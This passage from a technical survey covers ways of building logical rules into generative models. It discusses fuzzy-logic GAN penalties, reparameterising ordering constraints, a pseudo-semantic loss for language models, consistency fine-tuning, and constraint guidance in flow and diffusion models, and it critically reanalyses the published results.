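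An average also includes objects that the rule does not cover, and counts the rule as fully true for them. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects and the rule "if m, then φ". The condition m is false for the first object and true for the others, and φ has truth degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The rule counts as fully true for the first object, so the average is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83. Their guarded quantifier averages only over the two objects that meet the condition, which gives 0.75. This stops a generator from improving its score by adding objects that the rule does not cover, but it needs a condition that is strictly true or false. It also returns 1 when no object meets the condition, so a level without pipes would still score perfectly.

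### An early version for images

Marra, Giannini and colleagues applied this approach to image generators in *Constraint-Based Visual Generation* (2018). They treated a generator as a function inside a formula and a discriminator as a predicate. The usual aim of a GAN's generator then becomes one rule among others, which requires the discriminator to accept the generated image for every input.

One small test used about 15,000 handwritten images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Two networks, "next" and "previous", had to turn an image of one digit into an image of its neighbour, with 0 following 2. The training data contained no pairs showing the right answer. Training relied instead on logical rules, such as "if x is a zero, then next(x) is a one and previous(x) is a two", and on the requirement that applying both networks in turn returns the original image. Another test translated photographs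 of men's faces into women's faces and back.

The predicates in these rules were classifiers trained alongside the generators, so the classifiers' accuracy limited how well the generators followed the rules. A classifier that accepted every image as a zero would also satisfy the training rule "if the label is zero, the classifier accepts the image as a zero". The classifier's three outputs had to sum to 1, which prevented it from accepting every image as all three digits.

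### The Logic Tensor Network GAN

Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, combined a GAN with the LTN framework. In each training step of their LTN-GAN, the discriminator first learns from real and generated samples as usual. The predicates then assign truth degrees to the generated samples, and the connectives and quantifiers turn these into one score per rule. A weighted average of the rule scores gives the overall satisfaction S, and the logic loss is 1 − S. The generator minimises

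α × adversarial loss + λ × logic loss + β × auxiliary loss,

where the auxiliary loss is specific to the task. For handwritten digits, it penalises images that a classifier does not recognise as the requested digit.

The penalty weight λ starts low and increases linearly so that the generator learns the data before the rules strongly constrain it. In the simplest experiment, λ rises from 0.05 to 0.30 over the first 80 of 100 epochs.

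One experiment also adjusts each rule's weight during training. It multiplies the weight by 1 + η if the rule's score s is below 0.3, where η is a small step size, and by 1 − η/2 if s is above 0.8. Between these thresholds, the factor is 1 + η(0.6 − s), so the weight rises if s is below 0.6 and falls if s is above it. The weight moves only part of the way to its new value at each step, and it stays between a fixed minimum and maximum.

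Some predicates are fixed formulas and others are neural networks trained alongside the generator. The published training algorithm updates the learnable predicates on the generator's own loss. The logic loss can therefore fall because the samples improve or because the predicates give higher truth degrees to the same samples, and a high satisfaction score does not show which happened.

### Results on four datasets

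Upreti and Belle compared LTN-GAN with a plain GAN on three sets of points in the plane and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The quality score is defined differently for each dataset.

| Data | Quality, plain GAN | Quality, LTN-GAN | Logic satisfaction, LTN-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 0.183 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| Grid of four cells | 0.387 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| Two rings | 0.562 | 0.964 | 0.817 |
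| MNIST | 0.360 | 0.395 | 0.978 |

These gains are less convincing because the tables give one number per variant, with no spread across repeated runs, and the paper gives three incompatible schedules for λ on the ring data (2 to 10, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.01 to 0.2).

**Gaussian cloud.** The points should form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. The rule requires every point to lie inside a square and close to the centre. Both predicates are highest at the centre, so a generator that put every point there would get the best possible score. The results suggest that the logic loss pushed LTN-GAN in this direction and made the cloud too narrow. Its error in the standard deviation was 0.719, compared with 0.175 for the plain GAN, and its reported score on the rule was 0.916, whereas a cloud of the right width would have scored at most about 0.86.

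The quality score hides this. Half of it is 1/(1 + error in the mean + error in the standard deviation). That formula reproduces the published figure for all five LTN-GAN variants, but for the plain GAN it gives 0.55, while the published figure is 0.165, exactly 30% of that. The paper describes a deduction for low logic satisfaction in the other half of the score, and its table lists the plain GAN's satisfaction as zero. The plain GAN seems to have lost marks for having no logic module. Without the deduction, it scores 0.55 on this half, against 0.465 for the full LTN-GAN.

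The target is a grid of four small cells. One rule requires every point to lie on the grid, and four more, one per cell, require at least one point in each.

| Variant | Samples in target cells, of 1,000 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 607 | 0.745 |
| LTN-GAN | 1,000 | 0.638 |
| LTN-GAN, stronger rules | 1,000 | 0.591 |
| LTN-GAN, slow scheduling | 1,000 | 0.445 |
| LTN-GAN, fast scheduling | 1,000 | 0.179 |
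| LTN-GAN without rules | 57 | 0.718 |

With the rules on, every sample landed in a target cell, but coverage fell in every case, and fast scheduling cut it to about a quarter of the plain GAN's. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because Upreti and Belle define coverage as the share of grid positions that at least one sample reaches. With four cells, coverage can only be a multiple of 0.25, and it must be at least 0.25 if all the samples are in cells.

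The last row is also odd, because an LTN-GAN without rules should behave like a plain GAN, yet it put 57 samples in the cells where the plain GAN put 607. The two must differ in some other way, so comparing an LTN-GAN with a plain GAN does not isolate the effect of the rules.

The two-rings test gives the best evidence for the rules. The plain GAN put 231 points on the inner ring and none on the outer one, a clear case of mode collapse. LTN-GAN put 291 on the inner ring and 188 on the outer, and raised the share of points near a ring from 0.524 to 0.970. Removing the per-rule reweighting left that share at 0.970 and improved the balance between the rings (1 means equal numbers) from 0.785 to 0.900. A simplified set of rules reached a balance of 0.929. Upreti and Belle nonetheless credit this dynamic weighting and richer rules with better results.

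On MNIST, removing the logic lowered quality from 0.395 to 0.392 and the share of recognisable digits from 0.725 to 0.720, so nearly all of the small gain over the plain GAN must have come from something else. Removing the hand-made digit templates that the generator blends into its images lowered both scores more, to 0.367 and 0.685. The paper describes the MNIST training as a five-step demonstration loop, which is too short to establish much either way.

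### Two formulas that do not match their descriptions

The LTN-GAN paper prints the standard formulas for "for all" and "there exists" the wrong way round. For "for all", Upreti and Belle give a plain power mean with exponent 2, which favours high truth degrees, although they describe it as sensitive to low ones. On a batch of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 0.78, above the average of 0.7, and its gradient is nine times as large for each 0.9 as for the 0.1.

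The swap would matter most for the four coverage rules on the grid. If each point counts fully for its own cell and not at all for the others, the standard "there exists" with p = 2 gives an even spread over the cells 0.5 on each rule, or 2 in total, while putting every point in one cell scores 1 in total. With the printed formula, the even spread scores only 0.54 in total and the single cell still scores 1, so the coverage rules would reward a loss of coverage. That would fit the fall in coverage, but the paper's appendix describes the "for all" as similar to a minimum and the "there exists" as similar to a maximum, so the code may well use the right formulas.

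The paper also labels max(1 − a, b) the Reichenbach implication. van Krieken and colleagues call that formula Kleene–Dienes and define Reichenbach as 1 − a + ab. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, Kleene–Dienes gives 0.60 and Reichenbach gives 0.72. Kleene–Dienes also trains only one side of the implication at a time. The difference is minor on these datasets, because the only rules written as implications are those that keep points near the ideal radius of each ring.

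### Rules too fine for a penalty

In August 2026, the same two researchers showed in a follow-up paper, *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, that a soft predicate cannot enforce some rules. The paper considers tables of data in which one quantity, b, must exceed another, a. The natural predicate is σ((b − a)/s), where the logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the modeller chooses the width s. The truth degree is 0.5 when b equals a and approaches 1 as b − a increases.

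The gradient of this predicate is largest at b = a, where it equals 1/(4s), and decays exponentially on both sides. Only samples within roughly s of the boundary get a useful gradient. A sample that breaks the rule by much more than s has a truth degree close to 0 and gets almost no signal about which way to move.

The number of samples in that band depends on the resolution ratio R, the standard deviation of the data divided by the standard deviation of the difference b − a. In Alchemy, a dataset of molecules, one rule is that a molecule's internal energy at room temperature exceeds its energy at absolute zero. The energies vary enormously between molecules, but the energy difference between the two temperatures is tiny, so R is about 90,000.

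Suppose the generator has learned the distribution of each of the two columns but not how closely they move together. Its differences then spread over the whole scale of the data, R times too wide. If s matches the real differences, the share of samples with a usable gradient is on the order of 1/R. The generators trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 256, so at R = 90,000 only about three samples in the whole run would have one. A wider band would reach more samples, but real molecules would then score barely above 0.5, and the penalty would push the generator to exaggerate the difference.

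The experiments support this. They tested the predicate in three places and measured the share of samples that satisfied each ordering rule, averaged over the rules and ten runs.

| Where the rule enters | Alchemy | tmQM (metal complexes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Generator's loss, as in LTN-GAN | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Weights in the discriminator's loss | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Extra input to the discriminator | 0.14 | 0.29 |
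| Change of coordinates | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A generator that ignores the rule gets about half the orderings right by chance, and the penalty adds at most nine percentage points. In another test, the generator had to produce complete profiles of molecules with a requested energy gap. The penalty raised the average error in the gap from 0.067 to 0.349 standard deviations, and the share of profiles that met all the rules fell from 8.9% to 1.9%. On a dataset of chemical reactions, where R is about 1,000, the penalty raised validity from 66.2% to 79.7%, but the error more than doubled.

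### Generating the difference instead of scoring it

The remedy is to have the network produce a and a second unrestricted number z, then compute b with the fixed formula b = a + ln(1 + e^z). The added term is always positive, so b always exceeds a. In LTN terms, the rule is now built into a function that computes a value, whereas the earlier method used a predicate that scores a value. The rule becomes a hard constraint and no longer needs a logic loss.

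The same method handles longer sets of rules one variable at a time. If an energy must exceed b, the program sets it to b plus another positive term. If a variable has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the formula is l + (u − l)σ(z). If an equation fixes a variable, the program computes it from the others. Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, arranges the rules so that the limits on each variable depend only on variables that already have values.

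The discriminator also receives the new coordinates. Each formula has an inverse, so the program can convert the real data into values of z, which it rescales to a standard size. This lets a GAN learn a difference that was originally 90,000 times smaller than the data.

The table compares the method with the corrective layer that pushes samples to the edge of the rule. Both give 100% validity, so they are compared on the distribution of the differences, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 when they match and 1 when they do not overlap. The last column gives the result when the generator uses the new coordinates but the discriminator still receives the original ones.

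| Data | R | Corrective layer | New coordinates | New coordinates, generator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 30,000 to 7 million | 1.000 | 0.040 | 0.838 |
| tmQM | 23,000 | 1.000 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Transition1x (reactions) | 800 to 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.065 | 0.267 |
| New York taxi trips | 3.6 to 1,100 | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.340 |

On three of the four datasets, most of the improvement comes from the discriminator's input. This fits older practical advice to model small differences directly. Replacing the drop-off time in the taxi data with the trip's duration cut the corrective layer's distance from 0.574 to 0.134, close to the new method's 0.099. The new coordinates model such differences automatically, for many linked rules at once.

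Samples as a whole were about as realistic as before on the two molecular datasets and much more realistic on the taxi data. On the molecular datasets, the corrective layer had a small advantage on one of the two measures. The researchers also wrote down their predictions for a fifth dataset, of airline flights, before training on it. As they had predicted, the distance was 1.000 for the corrective layer and 0.086 for the new coordinates.

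The method does worse when differences are whole numbers or cluster at one value, because a smooth formula spreads them out. On six standard tables, most with R below 5, it did worse than the corrective layer on five when applied to every variable. A hybrid version therefore adds a short trial run and uses the new coordinates only for variables where an unconstrained generator breaks the limits in more than 10% of samples and no single value accounts for more than 20% of the real differences. The hybrid beat the corrective layer on three tables and tied on the other three.

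The guarantee covers only linear equations and inequalities that must all hold together, not curved boundaries or either-or rules. The two rings from the January paper involve both, since every point must lie on one circle or the other.

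## Logic penalties for text and other sequences

The semantic loss works on networks that output one independent probability per feature. In a language model, the probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) depend on every token before it. The probability that the finished text satisfies a rule is still well defined, but in general no known method computes it in a reasonable time.

### Why the exact probability is out of reach

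Suppose a model sets twenty switches in order, and the rule is that the last one is on. If the switches are independent, the network directly outputs the probability that the last switch is on. If each switch depends on all the earlier ones, the last switch can have a different probability after each of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 settings of the first nineteen, and the overall probability is a weighted average over all of them. Running totals make the probability of "exactly one of n switches" quick to compute, but they do not help here. They merge all settings of the earlier switches with the same number on, which is correct only if those settings lead to the same probabilities for the next switch.

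Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, point out that in autoregressive models even the probability that one feature is on is #P-hard to compute. Compiling the formula into a circuit doesn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the model rather than the formula.

One can estimate the probability of a valid output by drawing many outputs and counting the valid ones. The count has no gradient, so training needs indirect gradient estimates, which are often noisy. If the model almost never produces a valid output, the count is usually zero and doesn't show how to improve the model.

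### The pseudo-semantic loss

Ahmed and colleagues draw a sample from the model and, near that sample, replace the model with a simpler one whose features are independent. This lets them use the ordinary circuit again.

Take the two switches and the rule "exactly one is on", but with a model that sets A first. It turns A on with probability 0.6. It then turns B on with probability 1/6 if A is on and 3/4 if A is off. The outcomes "A only", "B only", "both" and "neither" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the valid mass is 0.8. The method has four steps:

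1. Draw a sample from the model, say "A only".
2. List every output that differs from the sample in one position, here "neither" and "both", and run them all through the model to get their full probabilities, 0.1 and 0.1.
3. For each position, compute the probability of each value given the rest of the sample. With B off, A is on with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. With A on, B is off with probability 0.83 too.
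4. Treat these probabilities as independent and feed them into the circuit. This gives 0.83 × 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.72, and the loss is −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33.

The exact loss would be −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Averaged over all four possible samples, the local estimate of the valid mass is 0.62. The approximation underestimates the valid mass here because it ignores the link between the switches. Going from "A only" to "B only" takes two changes at once, so the local model around "A only" gives "B only" a probability of 0.03, although its true probability is 0.3.

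The method avoids the worst problem of independent features. If the model produces "A only" 61% of the time and "B only" 39% of the time, every sampled value has probability 1 in step 3, so the loss is zero. The model can therefore satisfy the rule and still produce both valid outputs, though another loss has to set their proportions.

The local model is more limiting when a repair needs several coordinated changes. If two digits in a row of a Sudoku grid are swapped, correcting either one alone leaves the grid invalid. The local model assigns the full repair only the product of two probabilities, each of which may be small.

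Step 2 also requires a lot of computation, since the number of outputs to evaluate is the sequence length times the number of possible values. For Sudoku this is 81 × 9 = 729. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so applying the same procedure unchanged to a 20-token sentence would take about a million evaluations.

### Results on puzzles, paths and toxic text

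Ahmed and colleagues first tested the loss on two tasks with a clear right answer. One was to fill in the ten missing cells of a Sudoku grid, and the other was to find the path with the lowest total weight across a 12-by-12 map from the game *Warcraft*. For the map, the rule required only that the output be a connected path. The researchers compared networks that predict all parts of the answer independently with simple recurrent networks that predict them one at a time.

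| Share of correct outputs | Independent | Independent + semantic loss | Step by step | Step by step + pseudo-semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solved | 16.8% | 22.1% | 22.4% | 28.2% |
| Valid path | 56.9% | 61.2% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Cheapest path | 55.0% | 59.4% | 62.0% | 66.0% |

On the maps, predicting step by step raised validity by 19.7 percentage points, and the logic loss added another 2.4. On Sudoku, the logic loss contributed slightly more than the change of network. Even so, the best network failed on more than 70% of puzzles with only ten empty cells, which an ordinary solver would complete almost instantly.

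The third test was open-ended generation, with the rule that GPT-2 should not use any word from a list of slurs and profanities. The team gave it prompts from a collection of almost 100,000, drew 25 continuations for each, and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. The "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human-written text, so lower is better. The baseline, SGEAT, fine-tunes GPT-2 on its own non-toxic output, and the team added the logic loss to this fine-tuning.

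| Model | Toxicity probability | With listed words blocked during writing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 27.92% | 25.85 |
| SGEAT | 14.05% | 10.73% | 28.72 |
| SGEAT + pseudo-semantic loss | 9.80% | 9.20% | 28.14 |

Blocking the listed words makes the rule a hard constraint, yet GPT-2 still produced toxic text for 27.92% of prompts, because the word list is only a rough proxy for toxicity. Toxicity was lower with the soft penalty (9.80%) than with the words blocked in the baseline (10.73%), so the penalty must have changed more than the use of those words. Because the list is a rough proxy, the toxicity scores also do not measure how often the model still used a listed word.

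Ahmed and colleagues also checked how well the local model matches GPT-2. Its entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, averaged 35.08 bits, against 80.89 bits for GPT-2. Each bit doubles the effective number of outputs, so the local model covers roughly 60 trillion times fewer texts. The KL divergence from GPT-2 was 4.8 bits (3.3 nats), which they consider low, but they measured it only in the neighbourhood of the sample, so it gives no information about rule-breaking elsewhere.

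### Consistency between separate answers

A language model can also contradict itself from one question to the next, for example by accepting "it is an albatross" and denying "it is a bird". Models much larger than GPT-2 still have this problem. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues rewrote the rules in reasoning problems into logically equivalent forms. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when the same question was repeated. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), the newer GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of items in propositional logic but only 50% of items with nested negations.

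The exact semantic loss can be computed in this setting. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) query the model about each fact in a separate prompt and take the probability that the next token is "yes". This gives one probability per fact, and the circuit can combine these probabilities as if they were independent features. Compiling a rule and computing its loss takes 2.5 milliseconds. The drift towards a single answer does little harm here, because each fact has only one correct truth value.

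The loss has three versions. The negation rule requires the model to accept exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird", as in the two-switch rule. The factual implication rule requires the model to satisfy an implication, such as "if it is a bird, it can fly", and to give the first statement its known truth value. The combined rule also applies the negation rule to both statements.

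Because the truth value is known, the model can no longer satisfy the implication by answering "no" to "an albatross is a bird", the kind of shortcut that made the Mario pipes vanish. It must answer "yes" both to that statement and to "an albatross can fly". If it gives these answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the rule has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the loss is the same as in ordinary training on two questions labelled "yes". For true statements, the logic therefore works by deriving labels that the training data do not contain.

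### Training on seven subjects, testing on others

Calanzone and colleagues took their facts and rules from *BeliefBank* (2021), which introduced a system that leaves the language model unchanged, stores its answers in a separate memory and reconciles them there. They trained on facts about seven subjects, including the albatross, the daffodil and the computer, and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 others.

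The first model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. About 90% of the facts were false, and after training on the labels alone, the model answered "no" to almost everything. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the true facts, was 0.03. The logic loss raised this to 0.96, and when the model accepted an implication's condition, it also accepted the conclusion 99% of the time. ConCoRD, an earlier method that uses a logic solver to correct the answers afterwards, scored 0.91 on both measures. The advantage over plain training disappeared when 75% of all the facts about the seven subjects were labelled (0.95 against 0.97). The rules were most useful when labels were scarce, though plain training might also have done better on a balanced training set.

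They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In the table, "implications" is the share of rules with a true condition for which the model accepted the conclusion, and "negations" is the share of statements for which it gave opposite answers to the statement and its negation.

| Training | Facts (F1) | Implications | Negations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.30 |
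| Labels only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 116.85 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 62.21 |
| Factual implication rule | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 67.15 |
| Combined rule | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 62.23 |

The model trained on implications handled them almost perfectly, but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Only the model trained on the combined rule did well on all the consistency tests. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training does not harm fluency, but perplexity rose by 19% with the combined rule.

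The same models did much worse on EntailmentBank, a set of science statements linked into short proofs. All 2,635 statements in the test are true. The implication-trained model kept 98% of the proof steps consistent, while the untrained model's consistency fell from 87% on the shortest proofs to 63% on the longest. However, when the prompt asked for "yes" or "no", the implication-trained model answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave invalid answers to the rest. A model that always answers "yes" cannot break an implication, so the 98% is not evidence that the model learned to reason.

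The model trained on the combined rule did answer "no", but often wrongly. It kept about 68% of the steps consistent at every length, which was worse than the untrained model on short proofs and better on long ones. It rejected 486 of the true statements when the answer options were "yes" and "no", and 1,756, or two-thirds, when they were "true" and "false". Transfer worked better between related categories. After training on properties of six broad classes such as "dog" and "car", the F1 score on 432 of their subtypes rose from 0.21 to 0.72.

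### Logic losses for language models in 2026

More recent work shows how easily a logic loss can duplicate ordinary training. In *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, Deshmukh and Gupta (2026) trained a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma to judge whether one node in a described graph leads to another. Trained on labels alone, the model answered "yes" to every question and scored 27.7%. When they added a "semantic loss", which they call essential and whose weight rose from 0.05 to 0.30, the model's answers varied and its accuracy reached 70.4%.

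Their figures give little support for this. The untrained model scored 70.1%, and answering "no" every time would have scored 72.3%. An earlier version with a constant weight of 0.1 reached 81.8%, though they judged it weak on branching graphs. The added loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer ("yes" if a path exists, "no" otherwise), which is the ordinary loss for a correctly labelled question. It makes that loss only 5% to 30% larger, so the collapse probably had another cause.

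Other groups reward consistency instead of adding a formula to the loss. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) concerns language models that judge whether a text breaks any of several rules. Fine-tuning on consistent examples generalised poorly to new scenarios, so the researchers used reinforcement learning (see the section on posterior regularisation) and rewarded agreement between the model's verdict on the whole set of rules and its verdicts on each rule separately. A KL penalty keeps the model's answers on single rules close to those of the original model. Without it, the model could become consistent by changing correct answers to match a wrong overall verdict.

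*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses soft penalties to train a separate checker that reads the language model's internal states. For instance, the penalties push the checker to give opposite values to the claims that a solution is right and that it is wrong, and the same value to solutions with the same final answer.

Liu and colleagues' method, LoGIST, builds the logic into the input by converting each question into a decision diagram, a graph that checks one fact at a time until it reaches an answer. If the order of the facts is fixed, all logically equivalent versions of a rule give the same diagram. A small network turns the diagram into a vector that guides the language model. This reduced contradictions between equivalent questions, whereas putting the equivalence rules in the prompt made almost no difference (accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini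 and fell from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen). Like the logic losses, the method influences the answer but does not guarantee consistency, and it needs a formal version of each question.

### Sequences that keep the rule

Rules can hold throughout a sequence if the model has more structure. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) generates sequences of images from a simple game in which an agent moves around a walled grid. At each step, the model has a symbolic state, here the agent's position. Logical rules determine how an action changes the state, and a neural network draws the image from the state. The next state depends only on the current state and the new input, which is the Markov property.

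The state contains everything about the past that matters, so the model can merge all histories that lead to the same position. This removes the obstacle that makes the probability intractable for language models. A 10-by-10 grid needs 100 running totals, however long the sequence is. If two characters move at once, there are 10,000 combinations, so the method also uses an approximation, following a limited number of sampled states, known as particles, through time. Standard particle filters propose new states and then resample them to fit the observations, but the resampling step blocks the gradient. De Smet and colleagues avoid resampling by computing the exact probabilities of each particle's next states, taking the rules and observations into account. To limit the computation, they split the state into independent clusters and handle each one separately.

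They trained the model on sequences of images and actions, and compared it with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A separate classifier then located the agent in each generated image.

| Grid | Agent in the right place, transformer | Agent in the right place, Markov model | Pixel error, transformer | Pixel error, Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 91.39% | 97.17% | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
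| 10 × 10 | 30.62% | 89.63% | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |

On the larger grid, the transformer's images were closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but usually showed the agent in the wrong place. The agent covers so few pixels that misplacing it barely affects the pixel error. The Markov model scores below 100% even though its states always obey the rules, probably because the guarantee does not cover the network that draws the images.

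Users can also add a rule after training. In one example, a new rule barred the agent from the area to the right of its starting point. When instructed to go there, the agent stayed where it was and then carried on with the remaining moves. VAEL, an earlier model that combines logic with a variational autoencoder, could not process a single ten-step sequence on a 3-by-3 grid within six hours. The Markov model took about 0.25 seconds per training step on a whole batch.

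Part of the transition can be learned. In a second task, the goal was to predict whether enemies with unknown behaviour would kill the agent, and a neural network learned the enemies' moves within the known rules of the game. Trained on ten-step sequences with one enemy, the transformer did better than the Markov model on similar sequences (75.7% balanced accuracy against 64.5%). On twenty-step sequences, the transformer fell to 50.4%, no better than guessing, while the Markov model scored 67.7%.

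These methods require a state that someone can name, rules for it that can be written down, and a state small enough for exact calculation. A board game or a robot's position meets these conditions. In ordinary prose, the next word can depend on any earlier detail, and nobody has a short list of symbols that could replace the text so far.

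## Logic penalties and corrections in flow and diffusion models

A language model adds one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Flow and diffusion models also work in many small steps, but each step adjusts the whole output, so a rule can guide the sample throughout generation. Penalties during training and corrections during sampling are both difficult because the rule applies to the finished sample, while the network mostly processes unfinished, noisy ones.

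### Turning a rule into a distance

For continuous outputs, a rule is often an inequality such as a·x ≥ b, where a·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Its violation function is

ℓ(x) = max(0, b − a·x).

This is zero at every valid point and grows in proportion to the distance from the valid region. If the rule is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the point (−1, 0.4) has a violation of 0.6, and the gradient gives the shortest way back, which is to raise both coordinates equally. The slope is zero inside the valid region and constant outside it, so samples that break the rule badly still get a useful signal, which the logistic predicate in the section on fuzzy logic does not give them.

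Other shapes work similarly. For a ring between radii 1.5 and 2.8, the violation is max(0, 1.5 − r) + max(0, r − 2.8), where r is the distance from the centre. If several rules must all hold, the total violation is the sum of their violations.

### Logic-Guided Vector Fields

In *Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling*, Ali Baheri uses violation functions twice in a flow model. One use is an extra term in the training loss, λ(t)·ℓ(x_t), where ℓ is the violation function and x_t is the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line from a noise point to a training example. The weight λ(t) = λ_max·t starts at zero because points near the noise cannot be expected to obey the rule.

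During sampling, the method subtracts η(t) times the gradient of ℓ from the learned velocity. The strength η(t) is zero until t = 0.3 and then rises as η_max·((t − 0.3)/0.7)². Starting late keeps the corrected path close to the learned one. Baheri set both strengths by hand, while Huan and colleagues' flow-matching method adjusts its penalty weight automatically (see the section on setting the strength of a constraint).

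The correction can move a sample only a limited distance. For the rule x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 with η_max = 1, it raises x₁ + x₂ by about 0.47 for a sample that violates the rule throughout the run. If the learned flow alone would leave x₁ + x₂ below about −0.47, the sample can still end up invalid.

Three tests used points in the plane. The first used the half-plane rule above, the second used the ring, and the third had three circular obstacles between the noise and the targets. Fidelity is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions match. The table gives MMD in thousandths.

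| Test | Measure | Plain flow matching | Training term | Training term + correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | Invalid samples | 2.20% | 2.00% | 0.40% |
| | MMD | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Ring | Invalid samples | 5.65% | 3.45% | 1.20% |
| | MMD | 1.35 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Obstacles | Invalid samples | 1.70% | 2.50% | 0.70% |
| | MMD | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The full method always had the fewest invalid samples, but in the obstacle case it doubled the distance from the target distribution. Using only the training term made that case worse. Baheri suggests that the pushes from several obstacles can cancel out. Two of the three obstacles overlap, and their pushes are equal and opposite on the line between their centres.

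In a separate test on the half-plane, averaged over three runs, plain flow matching produced 0.50% invalid samples, the training term alone 0.20%, the correction alone 0.10% and both together 0.02%. If each run drew 2,000 samples, as in the main tests, 0.02% is one invalid sample in 6,000.

The contribution of the training term is hard to judge. In the published formula, x_t is a mixture of noise and data that does not depend on the network, so the term has no gradient with respect to the network's parameters and cannot change what the network learns. The code may well differ from the formula, since violations fell steadily from 1.78% to zero as λ_max rose from 0 to 20. The plain model's share of invalid samples on this one rule is 2.20%, 1.78% or 0.50%, depending on the experiment, so the drop from 2.20% to 2.00% is too small to be evidence of an improvement.

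The evidence for the correction is better. When the coordinates' sum had to be non-negative, the plain model's share of invalid samples rose from 1.5% in 10 dimensions to 14.8% in 100, while the full method's stayed at or below 0.4%. This rule suits the correction, though, because every coordinate gets the same push, so the largest possible gain in the sum rises from 0.47 in two dimensions to about 23 in 100.

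### Adding a rule to a trained model

If correction during sampling does most of the work, one can try leaving the training alone. Scassola, Saccani and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Conditioning of Score-Based Diffusion Models by Neuro-Symbolic Constraints*, start from a trained diffusion model and its score, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. Their target is the model's distribution p(x) multiplied by e^c(x), where c(x) is close to zero for valid points and very negative for invalid ones. The score of this product is simply

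score of p + gradient of c.

The unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 disappears when one takes the gradient of the logarithm.

The formula is exact only for samples without noise. At earlier steps, the method multiplies the gradient of c by a factor that grows from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. It then usually takes extra steps of Langevin dynamics at the end, where the formula is exact. Each of these steps moves the sample a little along the combined score and adds a little random noise. With enough small steps, this samples from the correct distribution, though it has trouble moving between widely separated groups of valid points.

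The function c comes from a logical formula. The statement "a ≥ b" becomes −ln(1 + e^(−k(a − b))), where k sets how strict the rule is. For clear violations this is close to −k·max(0, b − a), so the gradient does not vanish. "And" adds the values of the statements it joins, and "or" combines them with the product-logic formula, written in logarithms.

In one test, the rule for a table of white wines required a fixed acidity of 5–6 or 8–9, at least 11% alcohol, and citric acid of at least 0.5 unless residual sugar was above 5. Rejection sampling, which draws from the model and discards what fails, accepted 1.67% of draws. Scassola and colleagues obtained 86% valid samples without discarding any. Rejection sampling reached 92% rather than 100% because it used the same softened rule. The distributions of the individual columns were close to those from rejection sampling, with an average distance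 of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Universal Guidance, an earlier method designed for images, had an average distance of 0.29 and a worst case of 0.85. The wine result took 4,000 of the extra steps at the end, which reduces the computation saved compared with rejection sampling.

The results on images were reversed. The rule required two generated handwritten digits, as read by a classifier, to add up to ten. The method satisfied this rule in 96% of cases but produced only the pairs 2-8 and 4-6. Universal Guidance satisfied it in every case and produced all five valid pairs.

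### Guidance for "and", "or" and "not"

Many diffusion models can generate a requested attribute, such as "red" or "the digit 3", through guidance, which adds a term to the score that pushes samples towards the attribute. Combining these terms into a rule is not simple. For "red or yellow", the standard method averages the two terms, which can produce orange.

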